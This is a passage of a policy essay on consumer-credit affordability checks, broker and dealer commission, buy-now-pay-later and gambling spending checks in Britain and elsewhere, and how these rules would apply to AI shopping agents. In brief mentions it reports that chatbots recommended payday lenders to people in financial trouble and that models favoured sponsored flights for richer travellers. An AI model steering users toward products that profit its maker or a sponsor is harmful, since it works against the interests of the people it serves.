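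The worry about supply is weaker for software because an agent can learn about each customer at almost no cost. A human broker has to spend perhaps an hour asking the same questions, which makes small accounts unprofitable. The fixed costs would remain, however, and OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Google could bear them more easily than a start-up that wanted to compete by taking no commission.

The rules apply only to registered brokers and the people who work for them, and only when they recommend securities or investment strategies involving securities. Companies whose software gives investment advice generally have to register too, but a company whose AI agent recommends laptops does not. It could recommend a laptop to a student in the same words a broker uses to recommend a stock, and it would have no duty to the student under either rule.

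Registration also makes the duties enforceable. The SEC and FINRA can inspect a registered firm's records without waiting for a complaint, and can suspend or expel the firm. Advisers who find new jobs after misconduct still have a public record that customers can look up. A company that steers users through an AI agent's system prompt can rewrite the prompt overnight, and regulators may be unable to see the old version unless a rule requires the company to keep it.

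## Lenders and the duty to check affordability

A lender must check affordability whenever it makes a loan, whether the customer asked for it, a shop offered it at the till or an AI agent suggested it. A US broker, by contrast, owes his customer a duty only when he recommends something. The lender's duty is therefore the existing duty most likely to protect a shopping agent's user, as long as she borrows. If she spends her own money, hardly anyone has to check whether she can afford to, apart from some British gambling firms.

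### A household budget

Suppose the student with the £1,400 laptop applies for a 24-month loan at 10% a year, which costs about £64 a month. The lender needs to know her income, her essential spending and what she already repays on other debts. Her income falls in the summer, when her student finance stops and extra shifts replace only part of it.

| Monthly budget | October to June | July to September |
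| --- | --- | --- |
| Student finance and wages | £1,250 | £1,150 |
| Rent | £620 | £620 |
| Energy, phone and internet | £95 | £95 |
| Food and household basics | £210 | £210 |
| Travel | £85 | £85 |
| Existing card and instalment payments | £105 | £105 |
| Left over | £135 | £35 |
| After £64 for the £1,400 laptop | £71 | −£29 |
| After £23 for a £500 laptop | £112 | £12 |

A lender that looked only at October would approve the loan. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires lenders to consider the whole life of a loan and to estimate any foreseeable fall in income that could make a real difference. The student would probably fail the affordability check unless she told the lender she'd cover the £87 summer shortfall from savings.

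She might still pay every instalment by putting her summer groceries on a credit card, so the loan is a bigger risk to her than to the lender. The £500 laptop would fit her budget all year. The shopping agent chose the laptop, so it could easily have made that comparison.

The FCA's rules also bar common shortcuts. A lender can use statistics to estimate a customer's essential spending, unless it has reason to suspect that hers is significantly higher. It can't count a guarantor's promise to pay as evidence that she can afford the loan. If it raises her limit several times by small amounts, it must add the increases together and check again once the total is significant. It must also keep a record that shows the check was reasonable.

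### Why lenders can profit from loans that hurt borrowers

Suppose a payday lender lends £300 to each of 100 people for 30 days at £24 per £100, the most that British rules now allow. Each borrower owes £372. If 19 of them repay nothing, the other 81 still pay back £30,132, slightly more than the £30,000 lent. A lender with low running costs could therefore lend to a group knowing that nearly one in five would default.

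That lender would lose nothing if some of the 81 fell behind on their rent to repay it. According to a summary by the lenders' trade body CCTA (2017), the FCA's proposals were meant to reduce this "profitable but unaffordable" lending without discouraging loans that people can afford.

The price of a loan affects how many defaults a lender will tolerate. At £36 per £100, a lender would break even with 26 defaults instead of 19. A price cap therefore makes lenders choosier even without an affordability rule, so it is hard to tell the effects of the two policies apart.

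### Mortgages, credit cards and payday loans in the US

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that a borrower could repay. The rule took effect in January 2014. A lender must consider eight things, including income, other debts and credit history, and verify them with reliable records. A borrower can sue within three years of taking out the loan, and can raise a breach as a defence whenever the lender tries to repossess the home.

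Lenders could avoid most of this legal risk by making "qualified mortgages", which couldn't have risky features such as interest-only payments. The borrower's total debt payments also couldn't exceed 43% of gross income, so a household earning $8,000 a month could spend up to $3,440 on the mortgage and other debts.

American credit card issuers face an easier test under the CARD Act of 2009. They must consider whether an applicant can make the minimum monthly payments, given her income or assets and her existing debts. The FCA instead requires a lender to assume that she spends the whole limit at once and repays it in equal instalments over a reasonable period. On a £3,000 limit at 2% interest a month, a minimum payment of the interest plus 1% of the balance starts at £90. Repaying the balance over three years costs about £118 a month, so some people who pass the American test would fail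 the British one.

Payday lenders in the US have no federal duty to check affordability. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, adopted a rule that would have required most of them to work out whether a borrower could repay and still cover basic living costs. The bureau revoked that part of the rule in July 2020, before lenders had to comply, arguing that the evidence behind it was too weak to justify cutting off so many loans. Some states ban payday loans or limit them heavily. But most of the chatbots in the payday-loan test recommended Advance America and SpeedyCash to people in financial trouble, and federal law doesn't require those lenders to check whether a borrower can afford the loan.

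### Did the mortgage rule reduce defaults?

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2019) studied the 43% limit. The limit mattered mainly for "jumbo" mortgages, which are too large for the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, because the CFPB had temporarily exempted loans they could buy. The paper compared jumbo loans above and below the limit, before and after the rule took effect, and used the exempt loans to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

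Lenders charged 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more for loans above the 43% limit, or roughly $1,700 to $2,600 over five years on the average affected loan. About 15% of the jumbo loans above the limit disappeared, and another 20% moved below it. Such a small price rise would normally put off about a tenth as many borrowers, so most of the fall must have come from lenders withdrawing.

The fall was steepest among lenders that relied on brokers or other third parties to collect borrowers' documents. DeFusco and colleagues suggest that the rule made those lenders worry about mistakes in paperwork they hadn't prepared themselves. A lender might be equally wary of a customer whose application came from an AI agent.

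The benefit looks small. DeFusco and colleagues estimated that applying the limit to the whole market before the crisis would have lowered the five-year default rate on loans made in 2007 and 2008 by only about 0.2 percentage points. As many as 24% of the 2007 loans defaulted.

This is good evidence against the 43% limit, but weak evidence against affordability checks. Lenders had to verify income on both sides of the limit, so the comparison can't show what verification achieved. Before the crisis, lenders also often accepted borrowers' stated income without checking it, which makes the recorded debt-to-income ratios unreliable. And default rates don't count borrowers who keep up their mortgage payments by cutting back on food.

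The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020) replaced the 43% debt-to-income limit with a limit based on the loan's price compared with market rates. Lenders must still consider income and debts, but a loan's price mostly reflects the lender's risk of losing money. The new limit therefore uses credit risk as a stand-in for affordability.

### What payday loans did to British borrowers

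*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, by Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, comes closer to showing what happens to people whom a stricter check would turn away. The researchers matched almost every payday loan made in the UK in 2012 and 2013 to the borrower's credit file. Lenders scored each applicant and set a pass mark that applicants didn't know. People just above and just below the mark were very similar, but those above it were much more likely to get a loan, so the researchers could attribute later differences between the two groups to the loan.

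For the first two or three months, the payday loans slightly reduced problems such as going over an overdraft limit. But six to twelve months after getting a first loan, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on another debt, an increase of about two thirds. They had also applied for more credit elsewhere, so the payday loan added to their other borrowing instead of replacing it.

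The lenders presumably expected to profit from everyone above their pass marks, or they would have set the marks higher. So even a lender that judged its own risk correctly could leave its customers worse off. This is the strongest evidence for making lenders consider the borrower's finances as well as their own.

The result applies only to people close to the pass mark, and the harm was smaller for those with better scores. Credit files also don't show what the money was for. A payday loan that pays for a car repair and saves a job could be worth a missed card payment. In the US, several studies found that when states banned payday loans, people bounced cheques and used expensive overdrafts instead. The British loans cost around 500% a year, so findings about them may not apply to interest-free instalments.

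### Separating the checks from price caps

The FCA took over regulation of Britain's payday lenders on 1 April 2014, with new rules on affordability, advertising, repeated loan extensions and lenders' access to customers' bank accounts. The price cap followed on 2 January 2015, as the FCA's *Detailed rules for the price cap on high-cost short-term credit* explains.

In the first five months of regulation, before the cap, the number of loans and the amount lent each fell by 35%, according to the FCA. After this fall, the regulator lowered its estimate of the share of borrowers the cap would leave without access to payday loans from 11% to 7%. Wonga, the largest payday lender, said its customer numbers had fallen from over a million to 575,000 (*New FCA regs see payday loan complaints down 45 per cent*, Scottish Financial News).

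The 35% fall can't be credited to affordability checks alone, because the other new rules arrived at about the same time and lenders knew that a cap was coming. Later evaluations, such as the debt charity StepChange's *The impact of the FCA rules on the payday loan industry*, compare the market before 2014 with the market after the cap, so they can't separate the effect of the checks from that of the cap either. The 35% figure also covers only lending, so it doesn't show whether people were better off. If the people who lost access resembled those near the pass mark in Gathergood's study, most of them probably had fewer missed payments a year later, but nobody has tested this directly.

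New Zealand is a cleaner comparison because it capped the cost of expensive loans before it required lenders, from 1 December 2021, to follow detailed minimum steps when checking affordability. MBIE, the country's business ministry, investigated what followed in *Early implementation and impacts of 1 December 2021 credit law changes* (2022) and found that lending fell across home loans, personal loans, credit cards and car loans. Rising interest rates and other changes explained part of the fall in home loans, but the new checks mattered more for other kinds of credit.

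Lenders were refusing loans to people who should have passed the affordability checks, or lending them less, and customers found the questions intrusive. The ministry blamed the rules for being too detailed and for covering almost all consumer lending. Lenders also faced heavy liability for mistakes and interpreted the rules cautiously.

The investigation could find the rules' drawbacks more easily than their benefits. Its data stopped in early 2022, and most of the lenders interviewed already had fairly good checks, so it couldn't show whether careless lenders improved. Financial mentors, who help people in debt, reported that the new records made irresponsible lending easier to spot, but they expected most benefits to take six to twelve months to appear. The government softened the rules in 2022 and 2023, and the next government revoked the detailed steps in 2024 but kept the general duty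 to check affordability.

### Enforcement and the collapse of Wonga

In October 2014, Wonga agreed to write off the debts of 330,000 customers after the FCA found its checks inadequate. Customers of many lenders then began complaining about older loans. The Financial Ombudsman Service's consumer-credit complaints rose by 40% in the year to March 2018 and by 89% in the year to March 2019, according to Retail Banker International. The ombudsman had seen people with more than ten payday loans.

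When someone complains, the ombudsman asks whether the lender's checks were proportionate and, if they weren't, what a proper check would have shown. If the loan was unaffordable, the lender normally refunds the interest and charges, but the customer still owes the money she borrowed. This remedy works only if the lender can pay. Wonga collapsed in August 2018 under the cost of compensation claims, and customers with valid claims eventually received about 4.3p for each pound they were owed. Another large lender, QuickQuid, closed in 2019.

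The threat of complaints can still deter lenders, who pay a fee for most cases even when they win. But compensation came years after the loans, and lenders paid no fees or compensation on loans that customers never complained about.

New complaints about unaffordable credit card lending fell from 49,400 in the year to March 2025 to 8,800 in the following year, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. It is unclear how much of this fall reflects better checks by card companies, because claims firms, which bring complaints for customers, now pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, as Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* explains. The Financial Ombudsman Service also says these firms are bringing fewer unaffordable-lending cases and abandoning fewer of their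 cases. The fee probably discouraged weak complaints, and it may have discouraged some good ones.

Australian courts have considered how carefully a lender must look at an applicant's spending. From 2011 to 2015, the bank Westpac assessed home loans with an automated system that used a benchmark for modest living costs instead of the costs applicants had declared. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission sued over about 262,000 loans. The commission lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020, by two judges to one.

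The trial judge reasoned that people's current spending doesn't show how much they need to spend. Someone who eats expensive beef every day can switch to plainer food if he wants the house. That argument is much less convincing for childcare or medicine, and a spending benchmark doesn't separate costs like these from ones that are easy to cut. The British rule handles this problem better, at least in principle, because it stops lenders from relying on statistics when they know a customer's essential costs are higher. An AI agent with access to a customer's bank transactions could often tell which costs she could cut.

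### Buy now, pay later

Britain began regulating buy now, pay later loans from third-party lenders on 15 July 2026. This lending grew from £0.06 billion in 2017 to over £13 billion in 2024, and a fifth of UK adults had used one of these loans in the year to May 2024, according to the FCA's *Regulation of Deferred Payment Credit (unregulated Buy Now Pay Later)* (2026). The rules cover interest-free credit that customers use for purchases and repay within 12 months in no more than 12 instalments. Shops that let customers pay over time without an outside lender remain exempt.

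Lenders must now assess affordability before every agreement, even for purchases under £50. They must also explain the main terms and risks beforehand, contact customers who miss payments and accept the ombudsman's decisions on complaints. The check can be light if the credit is obviously affordable, an exception that may apply when the customer has recently repaid similar loans and has a clean credit history. But if she has missed payments before, or already has several plans whose combined repayments could strain her budget, the lender may have to look at her income and spending.

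BNPL lenders told the FCA that they feared having to make excessive checks on small interest-free loans. Some consumer groups worried that vague rules would let lenders approve unaffordable loans, while others expected lenders to become too cautious. The FCA refused to add detailed guidance. New Zealand's experience supports that decision, but the lack of guidance leaves the ombudsman to settle what counts as a reasonable check on a small loan, such as £40 for a pair of shoes.

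The main weakness is that a lender may not see what a customer owes to other lenders. Suppose the student buys four things for £120 each, using a different lender for each and repaying over three months. She owes £160 a month, more than the £135 she has to spare, but each lender sees only a £40 payment. The FCA doesn't require BNPL lenders to report their loans to credit reference agencies, although many report to some of them. An agent that made all four purchases could calculate the total.

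Lenders already offering buy now, pay later credit could register for temporary permission and keep trading. Payment Expert (2026) reports that they have six months from the start of regulation to apply for full permission. Clearpay, which has temporary permission, may now run soft credit checks, which don't affect a customer's credit score (365 Retail). It is too early to know whether missed payments have fallen.

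The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, the start date Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. It extends the old rules to loans below €200 and to buy now, pay later credit, according to a European Parliament summary. Lenders must assess, in the customer's interest, whether she will be able to repay, and can normally lend only if the assessment suggests she will. If a lender uses automated processing for the assessment, the customer can ask for a person to review the decision.

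The directive does not cover interest-free credit that a shop provides without an outside lender, as long as the customer pays within 50 days, or within 14 days if the seller is a large online retailer. Britain's exemption for shops' own credit has no such short limit, so a large retailer that also ran a shopping agent could offer instalments over a longer period there without an affordability check.

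### Who checks when someone else arranges the loan

The lender must make the check, whoever arranges the loan. 365 Retail reports that PayPal has told British shops it is responsible for complying with the new BNPL rules because it is the lender. The EU directive and the American mortgage rule also place the duty on the lender. A lender can pay another company to collect documents or run the calculation, but it remains liable if the check is inadequate.

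In Britain, the FCA requires a credit broker, which introduces customers to lenders, to pay due regard to a customer's needs and circumstances when it explains or recommends a loan. The broker must consider whether the loan is affordable and whether the broker knows, or ought to know, of anything that makes it unsuitable for her. If the broker promises to search the market, it must search as widely as it said it would. This is a modest suitability duty, but it doesn't require the broker to collect the figures in the student's budget.

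Even this doesn't apply to shops that offer BNPL at the checkout, because the government exempted all merchants who arrange it. The exemption wouldn't obviously cover an AI company that recommended a laptop from someone else's shop and introduced the student to a BNPL lender. Two companies could then show her the same loan offer, and only the one that didn't sell the laptop would need a licence. Germany may be stricter with intermediaries. Its draft law to implement the EU directive would introduce a licence for arranging loans and deferred payments, according to A&O Shearman's *Buy Now, Pay Later*.

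The lender can base its affordability check only on what it knows or can find out. The student may have told the agent that her hours at work are about to be cut, or the agent may have found three other instalment plans in her email. The FCA expects a lender to consider the information it already has and to ask for more where necessary, but the FCA's affordability rules do not require the agent to pass this information on. If the agent fills in the application without mentioning the cut in her hours, the lender may approve a loan it would have refused after a proper check.

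## Spending checks in British online gambling

Online gambling firms do not lend to their customers, and Britain banned betting with credit cards in 2020, but the firms must still look for signs that a heavy spender is in financial trouble. This is the closest British rule to an affordability duty on ordinary purchases, although it falls well short of one.

The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling firms in Great Britain, has designed two checks. The lighter one is already compulsory. The Commission decided in July 2026 to introduce the fuller one, called a financial risk assessment, but it had set no start date by mid-November.

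| | Light check | Financial risk assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net deposits that trigger it | £150 in 30 days (£500 from August 2024 to February 2025) | At first, over £5,000 in 24 hours; eventually, over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days |
| Trigger for customers under 25 | The same | At first, over £2,500 in 24 hours; eventually, over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |
| Data | Public records of bankruptcy, court judgments and formal debt arrangements | Credit agencies' records of defaults, arrears and debt management plans |
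| Accounts checked | About 20%, by the Commission's estimate | Under 0.5% at first, eventually under 3% |

Net deposits are what a customer pays in minus what she withdraws. The Commission first proposed counting losses, but firms objected that they would have to recalculate each customer's position after every small transaction.

### What the firm does with the result

A customer can keep gambling while the firm carries out a light check. Afterwards, the firm must consider the result with everything else it knows about the customer, act in proportion to the risk and record its reasons. The Gambling Commission's *Light-touch financial vulnerability checks* explains that a single court judgment, which could come from a parking ticket, may justify no action at all, while bankruptcy combined with other signs of harm may justify pausing the account. A deposit limit will often be enough.

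For the fuller check, credit agencies will send the firm an overall rating and details of any defaults, arrears or debt management plan. A firm that sees signs of financial trouble might cut back its marketing to the customer or help her set a deposit limit.

The government's 2023 White Paper, which the Gambling Commission quotes, called for checks on whether a customer's gambling was "likely to be unaffordable and harmful". The Commission now avoids describing its checks in terms of affordability. Rhodes (2026), who directs the project at the Commission, says in *Financial risk assessments pilot* that the new assessment is not an "affordability check", because it doesn't consider customers' income or how much they could afford to gamble.

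That description is accurate, and it shows how little the checks would do for someone like the student. Suppose she is 20, has £135 a month to spare and loses £1,400, about ten months' spare money, on an online casino over four weeks. The light check takes place once she has deposited £150, but she has no court judgments, so it finds nothing. If she never deposits more than £750 in a day, she won't trigger the fuller check even under the final thresholds. If she did trigger it, she would pass because she has no arrears.

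Firms must also watch for other warning signs, such as the time a customer spends gambling, and might identify her that way. But the two financial checks mostly find people who are already in financial trouble, whereas a lender's affordability check is meant to prevent it.

### What the pilot found

Between September 2024 and April 2025, several of the largest online firms sent three credit agencies the details of accounts that had passed high-spending thresholds. The firms took no action against any customer as a result. The Commission mainly wanted to know how often an agency could assess a customer without asking them for documents, which it calls a "frictionless" check.

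The White Paper had expected 80% of financial risk assessments to succeed. Rhodes's *Financial risk assessments pilot* (February 2025) reported that 95% of about 530,000 assessments succeeded in the first stage. Rhodes's second update of the same title, also published in 2025, reported 97% of about 1.7 million in the second stage. If firms assess 3% of accounts and 3% of those assessments fail, about one account in 1,000 will need another method, such as a request for documents.

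The 97% figure measures how often agencies could match customers to their files, not whether they judged them correctly. About 3% of assessments were "thin files", where the agency identified the person but had little information about them. The Commission treats these as showing no financial risk, but someone who has never borrowed, and so has never defaulted, could still be gambling money they need for rent.

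The agencies' results were also inconsistent. In the first stage, a "green" rating meant different things at different agencies, and in the second, firms still saw differences they couldn't explain. Some agencies use data from sectors that others don't. Racing Post's *Frictionless affordability checks pilot shows potential for 'confusion'* covered the problem early, and the inconsistency became one of the industry's main objections.

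Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, replies that the differences probably arise because agencies miss some financial difficulties or update their records at different times, and that firms' current methods are even less consistent. If she is right, the checks would mostly err by clearing people who are in financial difficulty. That should reassure solvent bettors who fear being wrongly flagged, but it means the checks protect fewer people. She does not say in any of her updates how often the agencies disagreed about the same person.

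The updates don't give the share of customers flagged either. They show only that high spenders were two to four times as likely as the agencies' comparison groups to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the previous year. If 2% of a comparison group had defaulted, for example, between 4% and 10% of high spenders would have defaulted, and at least 90% would not have. Without the true share, nobody outside the Commission can work out how many people the checks would disturb for each person they helped.

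### The July 2026 decision

The first stage will apply only to the largest firms. Its £5,000 threshold covers a single day, so a customer could deposit £4,900 a day for 30 days, £147,000 in all, without triggering the fuller check. Such a customer would exceed the later 90-day thresholds, but the Commission has not said when those will apply.

In *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), the Gambling Commission also promises not to punish firms in the early stages for failing to act on an assessment of a customer's finances, as long as they meet their existing duties. They will still have to carry out the assessments during this period. Firms had worried that the regulator would second-guess their judgment.

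The decision drew immediate criticism, and the opposition's gambling spokesman, Louie French, urged the government to "take control of the gambling commission" (Evans, 2026, *Data inconsistences and ‘self-harm on an immense scale’*). In November the Commission named the groups that will work out the practical details, and it plans to confirm the timetable at the end of the year (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*).

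The light check has a longer record, but the evidence on it comes from the firms themselves. Webster and Sutcliffe (2026), in *Financial vulnerability checks*, found that firms checked an average of 7% of active accounts in the first three months at the £500 threshold, and got 78% of results within ten minutes. Most firms found the information useful, though 68% had already run such checks voluntarily for years and another 26% had started in anticipation of the rule. The requirement therefore changed little for most firms, so comparing customers' losses before and after August 2024 would probably understate the checks' effect. The Commission hasn't yet shown that the checks reduce losses or debt.

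### Evidence of harm

The Commission bases its case on the higher rates of debt trouble in the pilot and on its disciplinary work, in which it found customers who had gambled large sums without any check or support. Firms may still send promotions to people who are already behind on their bills.

The pilot's comparison can't show that gambling caused the debts. People in debt may gamble in the hope of a win, and some people may both borrow and bet too much. The cause hardly matters for the checks, since someone in arrears is in a poor position to lose thousands of pounds.

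Another argument for checks is that losing £150 matters more to a low-income household, so a regulator should worry more about gambling firms' takings from deprived areas than about the same takings from rich ones. Some firms already used postcodes and job titles to guess whether customers lived in deprived areas and what they earned, and the Commission considered making this part of the light check. It dropped the idea because a bankrupt customer may live on a wealthy street, and because some respondents feared discrimination against people from particular postcodes. The July decision doesn't rely on spending in deprived areas.

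A shopping agent has the delivery address, so its maker could easily take the same shortcut and use the address to guess what a buyer can afford. An agent that showed cheaper laptops to people in poor areas would patronise some of them, and it would miss a student with little money who has orders sent to their parents' home in an expensive area.

The evidence of harm from gambling doesn't apply well to most goods. A student who loses a bet is left with nothing and may be tempted to bet again to recover the money, whereas one who overspends on a laptop still has the laptop and, if she bought it online in the UK, can usually cancel within 14 days. The thresholds wouldn't work for most goods either. A £100 weekly shop would trigger the light check in the second week, and a sofa could trigger the final version of the fuller check. Among things an agent can already buy, cryptocurrency is probably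 the closest match to gambling, because a customer can also lose a lot quickly and feel tempted to win it back.

### Privacy and customers who leave

Gambling firms will see part of a customer's credit record because she has spent a lot, which is harder to justify than a lender seeing the record of someone who has asked to borrow. The Commission addresses this by limiting the data, checking only the highest spenders and forbidding any commercial use of the data.

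Many bettors' complaints are about firms' requests for payslips and bank statements rather than financial risk assessments. Rhodes points out that no firm has acted against a customer because of a financial risk assessment. Racing Post's *what is the latest on affordability checks* says that firms began asking for documents under pressure from the Commission. Both can be true, and the difference is little comfort to bettors who are asked for documents. If the new assessments replace those requests, as the Commission intends, bettors would face less intrusion overall.

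An agent may need no new information to check what a user can afford if she has already connected her email and bank account. The danger is in how its maker uses that information. In the flight tests, models recommended the sponsored ticket more often to richer travellers, so a check that revealed the student's savings to an agent could make it more likely to recommend the more expensive laptop. The Commission's ban on commercial use would help only if the maker kept the check's result from the model that recommends products.

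Checks may also drive customers away. According to Racing Post, most surveyed bettors whom firms had asked for documents refused, and those who ran out of licensed firms either gave up betting or moved to the black market. A customer in trouble is better off giving up than moving to an unlicensed site, which offers none of the protections. Very few firms raised concerns about customers moving elsewhere because of the light check, but a firm can't easily see where a former customer goes.

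Racing gets part of its income from betting, and its leaders believe earlier document checks cost the sport tens of millions of pounds. After the July decision, *Irish racing braces for fallout from British affordability checks* (Costello, 2026) reported that British racing was set to lose hundreds of millions. Rhodes expects any fall in gambling revenue to come mainly from high spenders in financial difficulty. If so, much of the industry's loss would be money it had been taking from people who couldn't spare it. Revenue lost because comfortable bettors resent the checks and leave would not protect anyone. The share of flagged customers, which has not been published, would help to settle which kind of loss is more common.

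Moving elsewhere does much less harm to a customer buying a laptop. If she dislikes an agent's questions, she can buy from the shop's own website and keep her full consumer rights. But this also makes a duty that applies only to agents easy to avoid, whereas the gambling rules bind every licensed online firm.

### Spending one's own money

The most basic objection is that adults are entitled to waste their own money. A lender can reasonably question someone who asks to borrow its money, but a bettor with £5,000 in the bank is spending his own, and he may enjoy betting more than the holiday others think he should buy. Rhodes argues that gambling needs a financial check, even though buying a car or clothes doesn't, because Parliament has long treated gambling as a product that can cause harm and because the pilot found high spenders in difficulty. The first reason doesn't support checks on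 laptop purchases.

The Commission also stresses that the thresholds are not spending caps, and that customers who exceed them can continue gambling. This is a partial answer, because a firm can respond to a check in several ways. Reducing its marketing doesn't restrict the customer's choices, but it can also impose a deposit limit or close the account. Cautious firms may go further than the rules require, as New Zealand's lenders did with their affordability checks. The Commission has warned gambling firms against closing accounts or demanding documents every time an assessment shows a risk.

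One reply to the objection is that a compulsive gambler's bets don't express what he wants. Many gamblers set their own deposit limits, which suggests that they don't fully trust their later choices. But this reply justifies interfering only with people who have lost control, and a record of arrears is weak evidence of that. The reply also applies to some compulsive shoppers, but not to most people who buy an expensive laptop.

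Another reply is that the losses fall on other people, such as a partner, a child or an unpaid landlord. The weakness of this argument is that it also applies to other spending. Someone who owes rent and buys a £1,400 laptop is also spending money owed to somebody else. If this justified checks on bets, it would justify them on cars and weddings too, and few people would accept that.

A better reply is that a firm exploits a customer if it keeps sending him offers when it has reason to think he is in trouble. A rule against this restricts the seller's conduct and leaves the customer free to spend what he likes. The same rule would apply to a shopping agent with little change. For example, it could stop Meta's Muse from making unprompted suggestions when it has information that a user is behind on her rent, while still letting it buy whatever she asked for.

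The objection is weakest when the agent decides when to buy, as Alexa for Shopping does with price-triggered purchases. Pausing an order in the week the customer's rent is due would protect her choice without requiring a credit agency. The agent could ask her once how much she needs to keep in her account for rent, then check with her before any purchase that would take the balance below that amount.

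## Commission on British car loans

When a buyer needs credit, a British car dealer usually sells the car and also finds the lender, which pays the dealer commission. The company behind the student's agent did much the same with her laptop, though it had no laptops of its own. The FCA began reviewing car loans in 2017, and lenders are still disputing the compensation.

### How a higher rate paid the dealer

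Until January 2021, many lenders let car dealers set the buyer's interest rate within limits and paid them more for setting a higher one. In one type of contract, the lender fixed a minimum rate and gave the dealer a share of the interest above it. Suppose a buyer borrows £10,000 over four years, the minimum rate is 5% a year and the dealer's share is three quarters.

| Rate the dealer sets | Monthly payment | Total interest | Dealer's commission |
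| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | £230 | £1,030 | Nothing |
| 7% | £238 | £1,446 | £312 |
| 9% | £247 | £1,865 | £626 |

A buyer pays £835 more in total at 9% than at 5%, but only £17 more a month, which is easy to miss while haggling over the price of the car. Other contracts started from a maximum rate and cut the dealer's commission as he lowered the rate. Under a flat fee, the dealer earns the same whatever the interest rate.

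The FCA's *Our work on motor finance* (2019) examined about 1,000 loans from 20 lenders, allowing for each buyer's income and credit score and for the size and length of the loan. On a typical £10,000 loan over four years, moving from a fairly low commission to a fairly high one was associated with about £1,100 more interest, even under contracts with a maximum rate, which some people had claimed were safer. With flat fees, there was no link between commission and interest. Where dealers could set the rate, buyers with high credit scores often paid no less than buyers with low ones.

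These are associations in a modest sample. The regulator found no signs that dealers earned more on some loans because they did more work for difficult applicants. Such extra work would have justified a higher commission.

The FCA estimated that commission linked to the interest rate cost customers of the sampled lenders £300m a year. Its *Motor finance discretionary commission models and consumer credit commission disclosure* (2019) scaled this up to about £500m for the whole market, or roughly £540 for each of 924,000 customers. Some lenders told the FCA that they wanted to abandon these contracts but feared losing dealers to lenders that kept them. Dealers could demand this kind of commission because they controlled access to customers. A company whose AI agent shops for millions of people would have similar power over any lender that wanted the agent to consider its loans.

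### The rules that failed and the 2021 ban

Dealers who arranged loans already owed buyers the modest suitability duty that applies to credit brokers. They also had to disclose any commission that might affect their impartiality, and weren't allowed to benefit themselves by arranging a higher rate than the customer had asked for.

The FCA sent mystery shoppers to 122 dealers and other brokers, and only 11 mentioned commission during the visit, though others might have done so later in the sale. The suitability rule also did little to protect buyers, because a 9% loan pays for the car just as well as a 5% loan. The ban on exceeding the rate a buyer asked for seldom helped, because few buyers ask for a particular rate.

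From 28 January 2021, the FCA banned commission that depends on an interest rate the dealer can set. It had considered making dealers explain their commission in more detail, but doubted that buyers would engage with it. It had also considered limiting how far dealers could move the rate, but this would still have rewarded them for choosing the highest rate allowed. Banning all commission seemed too drastic. When the FCA announced the final rule, it estimated that customers could save £165m a year, about a third of the harm it had found.

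The ban still allows a lender to pay commission as a percentage of the amount borrowed. At 3%, a company that arranged the student's loan would earn £42 on the £1,400 laptop and £15 on the £500 one. It would still gain from a bigger loan, though not from a higher interest rate.

### Why the dealers were not fiduciaries

The ban applied only to new loans, and buyers with older ones sued their lenders. In the three cases that reached the Supreme Court, the dealer had either told the buyer nothing about commission or said only that a lender might pay it. The Court of Appeal sided with all the buyers in October 2024. According to Grant Thornton's summary, its ruling required brokers to obtain informed consent to commission. The lenders appealed.

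In *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court rejected the main argument, that the dealers owed the buyers undivided loyalty. Outside settled relationships such as trusteeship, someone who takes on another person's affairs owes that loyalty only if he knows or should realise that the other person expects it.

The Court found nothing like this in a car showroom, where any onlooker could see that the dealer was pursuing a sale. The dealer never said it was setting aside its interest as a seller, and offering to find the buyer the best finance deal wouldn't have implied that it was. Consumer credit law also treats the dealer as the lender's legal agent when it presents the loan, which is hard to reconcile with loyalty only to the buyer.

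The bribery claims failed for the same reason. In civil law, a bribe is a payment to someone known to be acting for another person, made without that other person's knowledge and consent. The Court refused the lenders' request to abolish this kind of claim, but held that the person who takes the money must be a fiduciary. Even a contract to give disinterested advice isn't enough by itself.

Some lawyers think the judgment leaves it unclear who owes a duty of loyalty. Hoyle (2025), in *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, argues that the Court didn't fully analyse what it means to deal at arm's length or in one's own commercial interest. A solicitor also works for money and still owes her client loyalty, so a profit motive can't be what distinguishes her from a car dealer. A better distinction is that the solicitor is hired to act for her client, while the dealer isn't hired to act for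 the buyer. This is harder to apply to a company that offers an AI agent as a personal shopper.

### Why Mr Johnson still won

Marcus Johnson succeeded under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act, which lets a court step in when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The Court said that hiding a commission doesn't always make the relationship unfair, so it looked at the whole deal.

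The lender had paid the dealer £1,650.95, while Johnson's interest and fees came to £3,023.20, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Supreme Court Clarifies Secret Commission Claims and Unfair Relationships in Car Finance* (2025). The commission was 55% of what the loan cost him and a quarter of the amount he borrowed. One lender had the right of first refusal, although the paperwork suggested that the dealer chose from a panel of lenders and recommended whichever product suited Johnson best.

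Johnson hadn't read the documents, which counted against him. But he had little commercial experience and the relevant statements weren't prominent, so the Court doubted that the lender could expect him to have understood them. It awarded him the commission with interest.

The judgment is relevant to shopping agents because the false impression came from standard wording. A company could easily have its agent tell every user that it recommends the loan that best meets their needs, while giving a partner lender first refusal. But section 140A covers only credit, so if the student paid for the laptop from savings, she couldn't rely on it, however large the hidden commission.

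### A compensation scheme that has yet to pay

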